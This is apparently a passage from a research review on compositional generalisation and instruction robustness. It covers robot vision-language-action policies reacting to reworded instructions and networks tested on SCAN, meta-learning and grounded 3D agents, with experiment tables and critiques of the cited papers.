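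To find such pairs, they generated many rephrasings of each task and had a language model propose phrases that differ by one edit. They ran each phrase in simulation, 50 times for π0.5, and kept the pairs whose success rates differed by at least 18 points with p < 0.05. They removed by hand any pair whose less successful phrase was ambiguous in the scene, such as "bottle" with several bottles in view.

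They tested 426 pairs for π0.5 without correcting for multiple comparisons. At p < 0.05, about 21 would look significant by chance. The swing in the stove example is far too large to be due to chance, but many smaller swings could be.

The swings were concentrated in tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, where 44% of the pairs showed a significant difference, compared with 5% on other tasks. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the result on other tasks is no evidence that π0.5 is sensitive to single words there. The 44% is above chance, but it is not the rate for edits in general, because the language model had seen earlier results when it chose the pairs.

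Deliberately convoluted wording produced the same contrast. It lowered success from 97% to 47% on fine-tuning tasks, but only from 52% to 48% on other tasks, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only on tasks where it learned to during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because a search for the best phrasing raised success on the other tasks from 52% to 66%, measured in layouts that the search hadn't used.

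Instructions containing "hot plate" did badly in every case, perhaps partly because "plate" names another object in some LIBERO scenes. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's score by 56 points. Ordinary wording can fail too. In one case, "fire up the stove" worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. "Turn on the stove" is a training instruction from LIBERO-Goal. If the test used a different scene, the instruction may have triggered the movement for the stove's position in LIBERO-Goal, but this is a guess.

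Watts and Cui also tested a version of π0 that had trained on several phrasings of each task. Rewording an instruction still changed its success rate by up to 61 points. It put the eggplant on a sponge 69% of the time when the instruction said "purple eggplant", but only 8% of the time when the instruction left out "purple". On another task, adding "purple" lowered its success rate by 30 points. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised its success rate by 44 points. A person would hardly notice that change, but it alters the tokens the model receives.

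Some of the π0 results do not point to memorised words. The word "pepsi" never appeared in the robot's training instructions, yet π0 scored 39 points higher with it than with the more general "soda". With standard wording, π0 scored 21 points lower on tasks with unfamiliar nouns than on tasks with familiar ones. The gap was only 3 points with the best phrasing that the search found for each task. Much of the apparent difficulty with new objects therefore came from how the instruction described them.

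Some of these patterns recur across tasks, so Watts and Cui had a language model turn the results into ten to twenty rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". A second model then rewrites each request once, following the rules, before the robot moves. On twelve held-out tasks, this raised π0's success rate by a relative 16% to 27% over the original requests. The absolute gains were modest because the starting rates were low. With requests written by people, success rose from 23% to about 28%. Rewriting without rules gave a little under half of that gain.

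For π0.5, the rules raised success on fine-tuning tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and made no difference on the other tasks. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on the few requests that used those words. The rewriting model makes the robot easier to instruct by translating people's requests into words the policy handles well, but the policy's own use of language remains as narrow as before.

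### The right bowl, but an unfinished task

*Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (Kurihara and Sunamoto, 2026) measured object choice and task completion separately in GR00T N1.7 to find out what goes wrong when an instruction reworded with a synonym fails.

Kurihara and Sunamoto used two LIBERO-Spatial tasks that share a scene, with one black bowl on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet. The instructions say which bowl to put on the plate and differ only in the landmark's name, "stove" or "wooden cabinet". The researchers replaced this name in turn with five synonyms absent from the training instructions, three made-up words, the other landmark's name, and a synonym for the other landmark. They counted a bowl as chosen if the gripper came within 10 cm of it.

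| Landmark in the instruction | Stove task: chooses stove bowl | Stove task: chooses cabinet bowl | Stove task: completed | Cabinet task: chooses cabinet bowl | Cabinet task: chooses stove bowl | Cabinet task: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 100% | 0% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Synonym | 94.8% | 1.2% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 0% | 67.6% |
| Nonce word | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.3% |
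| The other landmark's word | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Synonym of the other landmark | 0% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Landmark phrase removed | 0% | 8% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 4% |

The results with nonce words rule out that the policy does the right task whenever the rest of the sentence looks familiar. An unfamiliar synonym for the other landmark can also redirect the arm. "Hob" sent it to the stove and "sideboard" to the cabinet, although neither word appears in the training instructions. This is hard to explain if the instructions are a code in which the landmark words are arbitrary labels.

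On the cabinet task, the policy completed 67.6% of attempts with a synonym and 100% with the original word. The gripper came near the correct bowl in 54 of the 81 failures and near neither bowl in the other 27. It never went to the wrong bowl. The robot can pick up this bowl, since it did so every time with the original word. On the stove task, "hotplate" was the only synonym that clearly reduced completion, and it also caused trouble for π0.5 in Watts and Cui's tests.

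This standard for "near" is generous. Under a stricter limit of 6 cm, the arm reached the correct bowl in 156 of 250 synonym attempts on the cabinet task, compared with 50 of 50 with the original word. In many synonym attempts, the arm seems to have moved in the right direction without getting all the way to the bowl.

These failures also show why a stray path doesn't prove that the agent misidentified the task, although Kim and colleagues assumed it does. The evidence is limited to one model and two tasks, and most of the words that failed were names for furniture.

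### Where the reworded instruction goes wrong

In GR00T N1.7, a vision-language model turns the images and the instruction into a sequence of vectors, one for each token. A connector then mixes these vectors, and another network generates the movement from the result. To see where a single word takes effect, Kurihara and Sunamoto ran the policy with its original instruction but replaced some of the vectors, either before or after the connector, with those from the instruction for the other bowl. The table shows how many attempts out of 50 then went to the other bowl.

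| Vectors replaced | Stove task | Cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the connector: landmark word | 50 | 50 |
| Before the connector: rest of the instruction | 0 | 0 |
| After the connector: landmark word | 0 | 1 |
| After the connector: rest of the instruction | 0 | 0 |
| After the connector: images | 6 | 1 |
| After the connector: any two of these three groups | 41 to 50 | 42 to 50 |

Before the connector, the landmark word's vectors are enough to determine which bowl the arm goes to. After the connector, that information is spread over the whole sequence, and changing any one group of vectors rarely changes the bowl.

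The same method can repair failed synonyms. Kurihara and Sunamoto took the five synonyms with the lowest completion and replaced their vectors with the original word's. Making the replacement before the connector raised completion from 158 to 244 of 250 attempts, while making it after the connector raised completion only to 217. The fault didn't necessarily begin where the repair worked best, however, and Kurihara and Sunamoto leave its origin open.

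Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make the stronger claim that the meaning of a paraphrase survives inside the policy and that the action part then mishandles it. To test whether the meaning survives, they gave a policy a paraphrase and compared its predicted movement with those it predicts for the ten original LIBERO-Goal instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the correct task 94.1% of the time for π0.5, 67.5% for VLA-Adapter and 51.6% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance.

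So the paraphrases kept much of their meaning, but about a third of VLA-Adapter's predictions and almost half of SmolVLA's were closest to the wrong task. Misidentifying the task could still explain many of these two models' failures.

In a second experiment, Yin and Zhang gave VLA-Adapter a paraphrased instruction but, just before the last block of the action part, replaced the language model's output with its output for the original instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. The replacement supplies the signal that the action part was trained on, so a policy that used language only as a code for trained tasks would improve in the same way. The result therefore doesn't prove that the task information survived, although Yin and Zhang call it causal proof.

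Another of their experiments is better evidence. On eight tasks, they measured how rewording shifts the language model's output, and found 32 directions in which it tends to move. They then removed the components along those directions from the output for the two remaining tasks. This adds no information about which task the instruction requests, so any improvement must come from information already in the paraphrase. Success rose from 55% to 90%, although in only 20 attempts.

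Yin and Zhang attribute the shift partly to VLAs processing the instruction together with the changing camera image. When they gave VLA-Adapter's language model a fixed dummy image, while the action part still received the real one, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%.

As a remedy, they use T5, a pretrained text model with fixed weights, to process the instruction without any image. In VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, the original language model receives only the sentence "perform the task". They then train a new action part from scratch, using the original instructions and no paraphrases. The success rate on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA. It rose by only 2 points for π0.5, whose own language model still received the instruction as well.

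Simply adding T5 to VLA-Adapter gave a 47.3% success rate, because the policy kept relying on its old route for instructions. Success was 5% when the old route received a wrong instruction and T5 the right one, and 44% when the instructions were swapped.

Much of the robustness came from a text model that robot training can't alter, as with Hill and colleagues' agents. Yin and Zhang also built a small policy, ParaVLA, that keeps language and vision separate until the part that produces actions. They call its robustness to rewording near-perfect, based on 92% success with the original instructions and 91% with one handwritten paraphrase per task. It scored 72.5% on the full LIBERO-Para, so its robustness is near-perfect only for mild paraphrases.

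### Training on varied wording

The obvious remedy is to train on more phrasings. Li, Tan and colleagues did this with OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, keeping the same demonstrations but using 210 phrasings of the ten instructions. As a control, they trained another copy of the model for the same extra amount on only the original instructions.

| Version of OpenVLA | Original instructions | Paraphrases of the kinds used in training | Phrasings held out from training |
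|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training, original sentences | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, varied sentences | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Training on varied wording removed the average loss, even on a polite, wordier style that the policy had never seen. The retrained policy still succeeded only 2.8% of the time when given the instruction for another task, so it had not learned to ignore its instructions. A language model wrote all the paraphrases, and one of the researchers judged that about a third of those in the evaluation changed the task. Leaving these out did not substantially change the measured losses.

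Combining several phrasings without retraining helped much less. The original OpenVLA scored 53.2% when it generated an action for each of three paraphrases at every step and carried out the one closest to the other two. That is not clearly better than the 47.6% it scored with a single paraphrase. Averaging helps when errors are random, but the errors these paraphrases caused mostly didn't cancel out.

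The swings that Watts and Cui found in π0 show that varied training can remove the average loss in performance and still leave individual words that cause bad failures, especially if someone searches for them.

Kurihara and Sunamoto's repair needed far less variety. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 with alternative landmark words for three tasks, adding only one, "chest of drawers", for the cabinet task. Completion with four other synonyms, "cupboard", "dresser", "sideboard" and "bureau", rose from about 63% to 99%, averaged over three training runs. When they varied the verbs instead, completion was 67%. Training only the connector on the new landmark words worked as well as training the whole action part.

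If the policy treated each word as an unrelated label, retraining it with one extra name wouldn't improve its performance on four others. However, the retrained policy also drifts towards the bowl on the cabinet when it can't interpret the landmark. It completed the cabinet task in 20% to 30% of attempts when the instruction used a made-up word. This drift could explain some of the gain, but not a completion rate of 99%.

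### When a made-up word works better than a synonym

The same GR00T N1.7 model behaves very differently on another LIBERO-Spatial task, picking up the bowl next to the ramekin, a small baking dish. It completed 12.8% of attempts when synonyms replaced "ramekin" and 70.9% when nonce words did. The landmark phrase matters on this task, because completion fell to 7.8% when Kurihara and Sunamoto removed it. Restoring the original word's vectors before the connector raised completion with the synonyms from 29 of 254 attempts to 251 of 251.

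Kurihara and Sunamoto take this as evidence that the policy does not respond to the meaning of "ramekin". Because "ramekin" is a rare word, the policy may treat any strange string in that position as the signal for this task. A synonym made of common words, such as "small dish", would then resemble the trained instruction less than a nonsense string does. No experiment has tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, a single policy can respond to the meaning of "stove" and use "ramekin" more like a label.

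The results for "stove" and "cabinet" rule out arbitrary labels, but they don't establish a general representation. They also fit the lookup that Chen and colleagues described, in which a request triggers the behaviour of the nearest training instruction, because a pretrained language model represents "hob" and "stove" similarly. If the match is good enough to select the behaviour but not to run it accurately, the arm would go towards the right bowl and then fail, as it often did. Tests of rewording alone can't exclude this lookup, because a paraphrase always has a correct stored behaviour to retrieve. A request that combines familiar words in a new way may not have one.

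## New combinations of known words in text commands

New combinations of familiar words are a harder test than new wording, because an agent that uses commands as codes for trained tasks may have no correct behaviour to retrieve. Researchers have studied these combinations longest in text-only programs, where a physical problem, such as a robot being unable to grasp a bowl, can't be mistaken for a failure to understand the command.

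### Why a code fails

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. A learner generalises systematically if it responds correctly when words it has learned appear in new combinations.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into an argument against neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and a theory of the mind ought to explain why. As Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, a symbolic system represents the first sentence as a relation between two names, so it already has everything it needs to represent the second. A neural network may represent the whole sentence without representing its words separately, so success with one sentence doesn't guarantee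 success with the other.

Suppose a language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles it perfectly, and may even be the most efficient way to do so. But using a table doesn't explain why all four entries are there, since a table with three would work just as well for those three. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but objected that nothing in its design required it to.

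A task code is a table of this kind. An agent that uses one can respond to a new request by following the nearest trained instruction, but if the request requires behavior that no trained instruction required, every entry in the table is wrong.

### The SCAN experiment

The standard test of this ability is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced. (It is the 2018 paper that Li and colleagues cite for their worry about "trivial coding"; 2018 is the year of its conference publication.) SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 English words, and each translates into one sequence of symbols drawn from six actions. Take "jump opposite left after walk around left":

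1. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
2. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. "After" reverses the order, so the walking comes first and the jumping second, which makes eleven actions.

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks that read the command one word at a time, compress it into a vector, and produce the actions one by one. They tried 180 designs and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. For each split, the table gives the score of the best design on that split and the score of the design that did best overall.

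| Test commands | Best design for this split | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on it only by itself | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on it only by itself | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The first row rules out a code for whole commands, because a table of the trained commands would have no entry for the others. Even when the researchers trained the network on only 4% of the commands, it got about 93% of the rest right.

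Doing well on a random split of SCAN requires only a shallow kind of composition. SCAN has only 102 phrases without "and" or "after", and every command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by one of those words (102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910). In a random split with only 2% of the commands in training, every phrase in the test set had already occurred in training, about eight times on average. A network could therefore do well by memorising the 102 phrases and learning two ways to join them.

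In the harder "jump" split, the network trains on "jump", "walk", "walk twice" and thousands of other commands, and then has to carry out "jump twice". It almost never succeeded. It did much better in the same test with "turn left", which Lake and Baroni attribute to the action LTURN occurring throughout the training data, in commands like "walk left". The action JUMP occurred only with the one-word command "jump".

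Even on "turn left", where it scored well, the network didn't follow a consistent rule. In a typical run, it carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 commands it got wrong joined another command to a plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice".

So these networks could recombine what they had practised, but they didn't treat verbs as interchangeable. It is unclear how far this extends to other agents, because SCAN made the inference unusually difficult. It has only four verbs of this type (walk, look, run and jump), and the networks learned all their words from scratch. Nothing in the data marked "jump" as the same sort of word as "walk". After training, the network's vector for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the one for "look", while the closest command to "jump" reached only 0.15. Word vectors from a pretrained language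 model would have supplied much of the missing similarity.

Lake and Baroni anticipated this objection and added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. The network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right after training with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. The failure therefore wasn't only due to having seen no such combinations, though it shrank as more were added. The networks needed many examples of something that Lake and Baroni suspect people would grasp from one.

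Some of the errors on long commands came from ending the output at the wrong point. When the researchers forced the output to the correct length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

### Rules with slots

The other paper that Li and colleagues cite for their worry, *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2020), mainly reports a success. Its model, LANE, scored 100% on every SCAN split tested.

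LANE works with variables, which are slots that can hold any phrase. Given the command "jump after walk twice", the model first translates the two verbs, stores JUMP and WALK in a memory, and replaces the verbs with variables, leaving "x after y twice". One part of the model, the Composer, then picks out a phrase it can handle, "y twice". Another part, the Solver, translates it as "Y Y", fills in the stored action to get WALK WALK, and puts that back in the memory. The remaining command, "x after y", becomes WALK WALK JUMP. Because the rule for "twice" applies to a variable rather than a specific verb, it works equally well for jumping.

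LANE learns these rules by reinforcement learning, with a reward for output that overlaps with the correct sequence and a bonus for steps whose translation consists only of variables. The bonus favours a rule for "x twice" over a separate rule for "jump twice". The phrase that the Composer picks acts as a subgoal for the Solver, much like the layer of subgoals that Li and colleagues want between an instruction and an agent's actions.

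Liu, An and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed. Without the Composer's step for recognising phrases, the score on the "jump" split fell to 0%. Without lessons that progress from short commands to long ones, the model scored 0% on everything, including ordinary commands. Without the bonus, it still scored 100% on "jump" but 0% on "around right", a split that withholds every command containing that phrase.

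LANE found the rules of SCAN, but its designers had supplied the form that the rules take. They gave it variables, a memory, and a procedure that replaces phrases from the bottom up, which are most of what a learner needs for SCAN because the language is built exactly that way. This is still much less help than the model in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) gets. That model scores 99.59% on SCAN but receives a specification of the grammar.

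### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training but kept a standard transformer, with about 1.4 million parameters and no built-in variables. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains the network on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. In each episode, the network receives 14 commands with their translations and has to translate new ones.

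In one such language, "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "lug" means BLUE. "Blicket" puts the word after it between two copies of the word before it, so "wif blicket dax" means GREEN RED GREEN. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. In the next episode, "dax" may mean YELLOW or may be a word that repeats things.

The relabelling argument depends on labels that stay fixed throughout training, but MLC keeps changing them. A stored translation for "dax" is therefore useless, and the network scores well only if it infers what the words mean from the examples it is given.

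Lake and Baroni gave one of these languages to 25 people, who produced the exact answer 80.7% of the time. The best of ten trained networks scored 100% when it gave its most likely answers. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created the episodes by swapping the meanings of words of the same type. The table compares the results with those of LANE and ordinary training.

| Method | "Jump" split | "Around right" split | Longer commands |
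|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, ordinary training | 1.2% | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 0.73% | 48.87% | – |
| LANE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, MLC | 99.78% | 99.96% | 0% |

The same transformer thus went from almost complete failure to almost complete success on "jump" through practice alone. However, MLC's training data supplies the structure that LANE has in its design. A program generated the invented languages from a fixed set of rule types, and the swaps in SCAN required knowing which words belong to the same type. MLC also doesn't generalize beyond what it practises, as the last column shows.

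Lake and Baroni wrote that MLC answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but two papers from 2026 dispute this. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that good behaviour doesn't explain why a system must be systematic. They also report that the network behaves unsystematically on many problems of the kind it was trained on. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network and examined its errors. It scored 95.2% on new commands from the 200 test languages. But 178 of those languages each used three rule types that had already occurred together in training, so the test languages were new mainly in which word stood for what.

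Willkomm and colleagues' most informative experiment uses two function words, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps them in order. The network had practised both kinds of word, and it reproduced every example correctly. The researchers then tested it on commands that alternate the two words, such as reverse, keep, reverse. They also tested the two halves of these commands separately, first the inner phrase and then the outer step with the correct answer to the inner phrase already filled in.

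| Command | Both halves correct when asked separately | Whole command correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse, keep, reverse | 98.8% | 0% |
| Keep, reverse, keep | 100% | 2.6% |

On the first kind of command, about 80% of the network's answers would have been correct if all three words had been "reverse". Length wasn't the problem, because the network was always right when all three words were "reverse".

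The network also did poorly with types of rule that weren't in its training. In training, a function word always came after its argument or between its two arguments. When the examples put the word somewhere else, or introduced one with three arguments, accuracy on new commands fell to between 13% and 45%. Lake and Baroni had warned that the network would have trouble with untrained forms. Its failure on the alternating commands is more damaging, because everything in them was within the range of training. Nobody has yet tested people on these commands, and they might struggle too, though it's hard to imagine them getting both halves right and the whole wrong every time.

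### Which training combinations are enough

LANE and MLC were designed for compositional tasks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether an ordinary network would manage with enough data and size. Their tasks are mathematical functions built from modules. With 16 modules and three per task, for example, there are 560 ways to choose the modules. Each module is a table of weights, and a task adds up the weighted tables of its modules:

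f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x)

Here Θₖ is the table for module k, zₖ is its weight in the task, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and Ω is a final layer that all tasks share. The network receives x and a description of the task, and must produce f(x). The researchers held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks from training.

Performance on the held-out tasks improved with more training tasks and with larger networks, even though larger networks can memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The number of tasks grows exponentially with how many modules each one combines, so memorising them all eventually takes more neurons. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

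Redhardt and colleagues also compared ways of describing the task. With sentences such as "use module A and module B", the network's outputs accounted for essentially all the variation in the correct answers on held-out tasks (R² = 1.00). Listing the weights did just as well, and descriptions that a second network had scrambled reached an R² of 0.95. They conclude that language has no special advantage and that any description works if it preserves the information about the modules.

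Preserving the information in a task description is not enough for a network to handle new tasks. A unique random number for each task also preserves the information, but no network could work out what an unseen number stands for. The scrambled descriptions still followed one rule that the network could learn to undo. Riveland and Pouget's network with arbitrary task vectors had no such rule to learn, and it did poorly on new tasks. Unlike arbitrary labels, sentences have a learnable relation to the parts of the task, and that relation seems to be what lets a network handle new tasks.

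The choice of training tasks mattered as much as their number. Every module has to appear in training, and every group of modules has to appear at least once with modules outside the group. Suppose an agent learns "red" and "blue" only with balls and boxes, and "green" and "yellow" only with keys and doors. It has seen every word, but nothing in its training connects the two groups. Redhardt and colleagues proved that, for their tasks, different sets of modules can then produce identical training data, so no learner can tell from the data alone which answer is right for a new combination.

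The "jump" split of SCAN looks like a case of this, since "jump" occurs only by itself in the training data. If so, the failure of ordinary networks is weaker evidence that they can't compose than it first appeared. LANE and MLC pass because each adds something that the data don't contain. LANE adds a preference for reusable rules, and MLC adds experience of other languages in which isolated words combined normally. Lake and Baroni's networks improved when they were also trained on a few dozen commands that combined "jump" with other words, which fits this account.

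However, good coverage isn't always enough. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, for instance to sort the letters and then keep only the vowels. They tested the models on sequences that had not occurred in training. Some models were trained only on the final answer, and others also on the result of each step.

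The models trained only on final answers scored between 70% and 100% in some settings and 0% in others. Pruthi and colleagues traced the difference to new sequences that give the same results as sequences seen in training. For example, sorting a string doesn't change its most frequent letter, so "sort, then find the most frequent letter" gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order, and a model that has memorised one can answer the other. SCAN also has such pairs, such as "turn left twice" and "turn left and turn left", which produce the same actions.

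When the functions were random letter substitutions, so that practically every sequence did something different, these models scored 0% even on sequences of two functions. The models that trained on every step were almost perfect. With six ordinary string functions, accuracy rose from near zero to between 70% and 80% as the researchers increased the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. A test of composition therefore needs commands that are new in both their wording and the behaviour they call for.

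This result need not contradict Redhardt and colleagues, because the two studies combine parts differently. Redhardt and colleagues' modules add up, and all of them act on the input at once. Pruthi and colleagues' functions form a chain, in which each one acts on the result of the one before. Instructions contain both kinds of combination. "Red ball" is close to a sum, because an object can score for being red and for being a ball, as in the simplified model of Lippl and Stachenfeld. "Jump around left twice" is a chain. An agent could easily be good at sums and bad at chains.

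Models trained on every step did worse when functions appeared in different positions than in training, and much worse when the number of functions was very different from the number in training.

### Language models on the same tests

Language models already know the word "jump" from the text they were trained on, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain a failure on SCAN. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) trained two language models on SCAN's "turn left" and length splits, first by imitating the correct answers and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct output. For each score, the table gives the better result from two reward schemes.

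| Model | Training | "Turn left" split | Longer commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Imitation | 69.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Reinforcement added | 71.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Imitation | 78.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Reinforcement added | 79.1% | 22.7% |

On "turn left", these scores are well below the 90% that Lake and Baroni's tiny networks reached, and on longer commands the best score is only slightly above those networks' 21%. Pretraining evidently doesn't ensure that a model keeps using words flexibly after training on a narrow set of commands. When the models trained by imitation made mistakes, they often reproduced a familiar pattern from training. A VLA's training also goes from broad pretraining to narrow imitation.

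These results are weak evidence about the best language models of 2026, because both models are small and date from 2024. SCAN is also an odd test for a model that can reason in writing before it answers, since the model could work through the command one phrase at a time, as in the example above. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) asked models to state the rules behind a set of data and found some benefit from such reasoning. Reasoning models generally made fewer errors than the others while keeping their rules fairly compact, though they still fell short in most settings. The models in that paper, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7, are also well behind current ones.

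### Words without a scene

A model that can learn SCAN perfectly would do equally well if someone swapped the output symbols JUMP and WALK throughout the data before training. A perfect score therefore shows that the model combines words into the right pattern of symbols. It is not evidence that "jump" refers to jumping, because the test only checks the symbols and no agent carries out the actions.

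The correct output in SCAN also depends on the command alone. For "go to the red ball", the right movements depend on where the ball is, and the agent has to find it among other things that may also be red or round. An agent could master every combination in a text benchmark and still go to the wrong object. An agent that fails in text might still succeed in a scene that leaves only one sensible way to interpret the phrase. Later tests such as gSCAN therefore place the commands in a world containing objects.

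## New combinations in agents that see and act

Having to find objects and move to them could make it harder for an agent to follow new combinations of words. But a room contains information that text lacks, and some agents seem to benefit from it.

### Lifting objects that the agent had only looked for

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D room. The agent sees the room from its own viewpoint and chooses among 26 actions at each step. It has a small network for images and a small recurrent network for words, and it learns the words from scratch. Unlike LANE, it has no built-in slots or rules.

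To follow "find a helicopter", the agent had to come within two metres of the helicopter and keep looking at it without picking it up. To follow "lift a helicopter", the agent had to hold the helicopter more than half a metre up for two seconds. The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. Each room contained two objects in random positions, and choosing the wrong one ended the attempt without a reward.

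Hill and colleagues then asked the agent to lift the objects that it had only ever found, and it did so almost perfectly. In a second version, the agent had lifted all the objects in training, but only in response to instructions that named them by colour ("lift a green object"). It did equally well when the test instructions named them by type.

"Lift a helicopter" was not a trained instruction, so a code for trained tasks would have no entry for it. Following the nearest trained instruction would also fail, because "find a helicopter" would make the agent stand and look at the helicopter, and "lift a pencil" would make it try to lift a pencil. To succeed, the agent had to combine the verb from one instruction with the noun from another.

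A harder test added a bed, a tray and three small objects to the room. The agent learned to lift every small object but put only some of them on the bed or tray. When asked to put the others there, it succeeded over 90% of the time. Each placement takes dozens of steps because the agent has to find the object, carry it past obstacles such as the head of the bed, and drop it in the right place.

Hill and colleagues point out that control in this room is far simpler than in the real world, and that lifting hardly depends on an object's shape. One lifting routine therefore works for every object, and the agent only has to aim it at the right one. A real gripper may need a different grasp for each object, and then knowing what "lift" means isn't enough to lift a new one.

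### Negation needs more examples

The same agent had much more trouble with "not". Hill and colleagues put two objects in the room and gave instructions such as "find a not box", which meant going to the other object. The agent learned to find every object, but practised negation with only some of the words. The table gives its scores for the words it had practised negating and for the others, where guessing would score 50% in either case.

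| Words practised with "not" | Practised words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

When the agent had practised "not" with six words, it did worse than chance on other words, because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a name for the other objects practised with "not". This would be close to a code, in which the agent memorises a separate meaning for each phrase. After practising with 100 words, the agent did much better but still fell well short of treating "not" as a rule that applies to any noun.

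The number of examples needed varies, however. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that negation generalised after only about six training instructions. Their agents worked in grid worlds and received logical formulas instead of sentences. A separate program split long instructions into single tasks.

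All the agent designs that León and colleagues tried did about equally well on the training instructions, but only those whose image network had filters that lined up with the tiles of the grid could follow new ones. To check that these agents weren't just good at reaching objects quickly, the researchers also gave them deceptive instructions to reach objects that carried a penalty. An agent that follows its instructions should earn much less on these.

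### What the surroundings contribute

Hill and colleagues wanted to know why their agent generalised better than the networks in text experiments, so they changed its surroundings while keeping the instructions the same. In one comparison, the agent worked either in a 3D room or in a flat grid that it saw from above. In another, almost the same network saw only a still image of the first view of the room and had to identify whether the named object was on the left or the right.

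| Task | Setting | Trained combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Grid seen from above | 99% | 91% |
| Colour and shape | 3D room | 98% | 97% |
| Putting objects on a bed | Grid seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Putting objects on a bed | Grid, view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Putting objects on a bed | 3D room | 99% | 63% |
| Colour and shape, second comparison | Still image | 95% | 80% |
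| Colour and shape, second comparison | Agent that moves in the room | 100% | 100% |

The first difference, 91% against 97%, could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only five training runs. The other two differences are clearer.

Most of the advantage of the 3D room in the putting task came from the viewpoint. In a view centred on the agent, an object two squares ahead looks the same wherever the agent is standing, so what it learns in one place applies in others. In a fixed view from above, it has to learn the task separately for each place. The moving agent probably did better than the still-image network because it saw each object from many angles and distances, which Hill and colleagues compare to extra training data.

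The amount of practice mattered here too. The agent scored 63% in the 3D room, far below the 90% in the earlier putting test, but it had practised putting with only three objects and had to extend the skill to seven others.

### An agent without instructions

The regular language in these experiments might have taught the agent to divide the world into colours, shapes and actions. To test this, Hill and colleagues built a grid task that an agent can do with or without an instruction. The grid contains four objects of one type and four of another, such as red squares and red circles. In each attempt, only one type earns a reward, and collecting an object of the wrong type ends the attempt.

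One agent received the name of the object type that earned a reward. The other received no instruction, so it had to guess its first object. If that object earned a reward, it had to collect the rest of the same type. Both agents trained on half of the combinations of colour and shape and were tested on the other half. To make the comparison fair, Hill and colleagues counted only attempts in which the first object was correct.

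The agent without instructions scored somewhat lower than the agent with them on both the new combinations and the trained ones. The two gaps were similar in size and almost disappeared with more training, so the agents generalised about equally well. Hill and colleagues call this inconclusive, but say it raises the possibility that language "may not be playing a significant role" in their other results.

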